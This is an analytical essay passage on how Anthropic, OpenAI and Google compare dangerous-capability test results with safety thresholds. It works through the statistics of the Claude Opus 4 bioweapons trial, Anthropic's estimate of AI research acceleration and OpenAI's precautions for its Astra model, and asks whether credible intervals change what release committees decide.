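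Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a numerical margin, a "6× buffer", so that tests would leave room for a large increase in training scale before a model became dangerous. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that numerical predictions might become necessary later. In the current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

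OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares test results with indicative thresholds, then relies on judgement. If a model stays below the thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that it isn't dangerous or request further study. The group also considers how reliable the tests were. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. This is a reason for caution about scores just below a threshold, but the framework doesn't specify how close is too close. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices, still based on the Preparedness Framework, fit the EU code and a Californian transparency law.

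According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an internal body at Google has to approve the safety argument before the company can deploy a model broadly. Earlier versions of Google's framework used early-warning tests, with alert levels meant to leave a buffer below the dangerous level. A review of the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds it improved overall but calls its new governance section thin and says much still depends on internal judgement.

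### Three ways to compare a result with a threshold

The simplest rule is to act when the point estimate passes the threshold. Another is to use one end of the interval. A committee that acts when the upper end passes the threshold needs strong evidence of safety to hold off, while one that waits for the lower end to pass needs strong evidence of danger to act.

The table gives the chance that the committee restricts a model under each rule, assuming normally distributed test error and a 95% interval.

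| True value | Estimate above threshold | Upper end above threshold | Lower end above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors below the threshold | 2% | 48% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 standard error below | 16% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Exactly at the threshold | 50% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 standard error above | 84% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 2 standard errors above | 98% | more than 99.9% | 52% |

These rules also give developers different incentives for testing. Under the upper-end rule, a company with a safe model benefits from running more attempts, because a narrower interval is more likely to fall entirely below the threshold. Under the lower-end rule, a company with a dangerous model benefits from running very few attempts.

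The third design requires action when the committee judges that danger "cannot be ruled out". It resembles the upper-end rule but can also account for doubts that no interval covers, such as whether the testers used the right tools. Its weakness is that nobody has to state what probability of danger is acceptable. A posterior distribution almost always leaves some probability beyond the threshold, so a strict committee could never rule danger out and a lenient one could do so at will. The cost-based cut-off described at the start avoids both problems by fixing the acceptable probability in advance.

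### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including filters for dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons capable of mass harm. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for every earlier model.

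At the time, Anthropic's rules asked for a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, so the burden of proof was on showing safety. This mattered for a small trial reported in Opus 4's system card, in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% ± 13% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable.

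On the point estimate alone, Opus 4 passed. But if the ± figures are 95% margins, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√[(6.6/25)² + (6.6/63)²] ≈ 0.28

The 95% interval for the ratio then runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. With a nearly flat prior, there is about a 36% probability that the true ratio was above 2.8. That probability becomes 43% if the ± figures are standard errors, or 29% if they are standard deviations between people. The upper end of the interval is above 2.8 in every case.

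Anthropic considered the result too close to rule the danger out, so a formal interval would have led to the same decision. If the company had been following the point estimate, an interval would have changed the outcome. An interval from a much larger trial could also have changed the outcome in the other direction, but bringing the upper end below 2.8, with the ratio still at 2.53, would have taken about 30 times as many participants. Even then, a precise result from one trial might not have settled the matter, because Anthropic had other evidence about the model to consider.

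Applying the safeguards at a probability of 36% makes sense if a missed danger is at least about twice as bad as needless safeguards, and few people would dispute that it is here. The company could still release the model under ASL-3, so needless safeguards would have meant spending money on them and refusing some harmless requests. If the rule's only remedy had been to withhold the model, the committee would have been under more pressure to conclude that the danger was ruled out.

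### What Anthropic has changed since

The same standard became harder to apply as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting difficult and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, in effect taking a precaution without waiting to resolve the uncertainty.

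Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

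A credible interval can have less effect under the current policy than it could in 2025, when the safeguards a model needed before release depended on which side of a threshold it was judged to fall. Now, crossing the threshold for automated research leads to security projects, more logging of internal work, alignment tests and published reports. These may be valuable, but a committee could agree that the threshold had been crossed and still release the model. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy, from July, as current on 2 December.

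Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections. According to Webull's news report on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic now acts as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly assisting people who seek chemical or biological weapons. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty.

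The ratings are hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, citing four supporting arguments that each rate it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and readers can't combine them without knowing what probability each phrase stands for. An external review of the February report, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

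### An estimate just below two

A more recent dispute has the same structure as the Opus 4 case but involves better statistics. Under Anthropic's current policy, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double. A year at double the pace brings as much progress as two normal years, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" this pace, and compares it both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

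This threshold uses several standards of proof. "Plausible" could mean a probability of 20%, "likely" presumably means more than 50%, and "observe or expect" could mean almost anything. So an analyst could calculate a posterior for the pace of progress and still not know whether the threshold had been crossed.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private report, calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

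Nobody could measure a pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

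METR also made its own estimate from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The table applies the designs to this estimate and to the Opus 4 trial. The probabilities assume a nearly flat prior and a roughly normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

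| | Claude Opus 4 trial | Pace of progress at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.8 | 2 |
| Estimate (95% interval) | 2.53 (1.4–4.4) | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Act if the estimate is above the threshold | No | No |
| Act if the upper end is above it | Yes | Yes |
| Act if the lower end is above it | No | No |
| Probability of being above it | about 36% | about 40% |
| Act if that probability exceeds 10% | Yes | Yes |
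| Act if it exceeds 50% | No | No |

In both cases the estimate is a little below the threshold and the interval extends well beyond it, so the interval can change the decision. If METR had found a pace of 1.2 with an interval from 1.1 to 1.3, or 4 with an interval from 3 to 5, the choice of design from the table would not have changed the decision.

Brinsa explains that the interval for the pace of progress covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those that changed an assumption about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. If that figure had the same relative uncertainty, the probability of a doubling would be only about 4%, and a committee with a 10% cut-off would no longer act. The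 choice of analysis would then affect the decision more than whether the committee saw the interval. METR's reported estimate also compares recent progress with one earlier period, whereas Anthropic's policy requires two comparisons.

Readers of the same evidence reached different conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who hadn't worked on the assessment, took METR's public report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

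To settle that question, the company needed a forecast for future models, which calls for a wider range than an interval for past progress. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing some of the forecasts, and the filing gives neither the expected acceleration nor a date. Allowing a decision based on expectations makes sense because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, but outsiders cannot tell how probable the company thought a doubling was, or what would have changed its mind.

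### OpenAI's precautions for Astra

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have "Critical" cybersecurity ability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has this ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Because of this possibility, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model.

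Under the precautions, monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and many training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met the new security rules. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

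OpenAI later judged the model to be Critical, so waiting for confirmation would have left it under weaker safeguards for more than three weeks. The August account gave no probability for "may", so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have done the same at 5% or only at 50%. An interval would not have changed this outcome, because the company was already acting as if the dangerous end were true. It could have helped OpenAI choose which jobs to pause first, or explain to staff why the delay was justified.

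### What is known about readers of AI evaluations

Company documents describe decisions but give little idea of how the people making them read test results. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence from interviews with 19 people who had used AI benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, product development and policy. Across these settings, people treated benchmark scores as a sign of how AI models compared with one another, but they disagreed on whether a better score was enough to base a decision on. Academics generally found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, whereas people in product and policy roles often found benchmarks, including those their own organisations had built, inadequate for substantive decisions.

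The interviewees' main complaints were that benchmarks had poorly defined goals and did not reflect real use. An interval would not fix either problem, and it could make a benchmark of doubtful relevance look more scientific than it is. But the finding that people use scores to compare models is a good argument for reporting uncertainty, because small leads can fall within the margin of error.

Nineteen interviews can show the range of ways people use benchmarks, but not how common each one is. Hardy and colleagues did not test intervals in the interviews. They also relied on what people said about their own decisions, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them, as the chart ratings at the Paris climate conference showed.

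No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned readers of AI evaluation results to see intervals or not and then compared their decisions, so nobody knows whether credible intervals change what release committees do. The closest evidence comes from the experiments with weather forecasts, inflation charts and development programmes, where readers had different incentives and mostly less at stake.

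Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could simulate AI models with known success rates, write short evaluation reports about them, and ask readers whether to release or restrict each model. Some readers would see only a score, others a score with a credible interval, and others an exceedance probability with a cut-off. Because the researchers would know the true rates and could specify how serious each kind of error would be, they could measure whether decisions improved as well as whether they changed. If each reader judged one report, the researchers would need about 170 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who restrict a model. No company has a release committee of that size, but staff at regulators, auditors and AI companies could take part, and each could judge several reports.

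### Caution or cover

People who favour intervals expect them to make committees more careful, and the company decisions offer some support for this. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 and raised its misalignment rating because it was uncertain, and OpenAI tightened security before it was sure about Astra. Wide intervals also led the development officials Vivalt and Coville studied to move money into research, and a release committee could order more tests.

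This support is weaker than it looks because the companies expressed their uncertainty mostly in words. Their decisions show that acknowledging doubt can affect what a company does, but an interval might have added nothing. The companies also chose which decisions to publicise, and one that released its model despite seeing a wide interval would have little reason to say so.

The opposite worry is that a wide interval lets people do what they already wanted. If the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold is 2, an executive who wants to proceed can correctly say that the data are consistent with less than a doubling, and a critic can just as correctly point to the upper end. Like the Paris negotiators, people with a position to defend may be the slowest to change their minds.

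But a point estimate can also give a company more leeway than an interval would, as it did in the August risk report. "Less than a factor of two" was consistent with a central estimate just under two, but it left readers with the impression that Anthropic had a clearer result than it did. Publishing an interval that extended past two would have made that impression hard to sustain.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a committee reasoned soundly or used uncertainty as an excuse. An imprecise result should often leave a committee close to its prior, so an honest committee and one looking for an excuse could both see a wide interval and release the model. The difference would show only if the committee had written down its prior and the highest probability of danger it would accept before the results arrived. Members could then defend keeping their earlier view, but they could not quietly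 change that limit.

Anthropic's policy already provides some ways to check this. The company shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and an outside reviewer must comment when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Redactions limited what METR could show readers in November, but a cut-off and the probability of exceeding it would be much easier to publish than the data behind them. They would reveal little about how to build a better model and would let outsiders see whether the company had followed its own rule.
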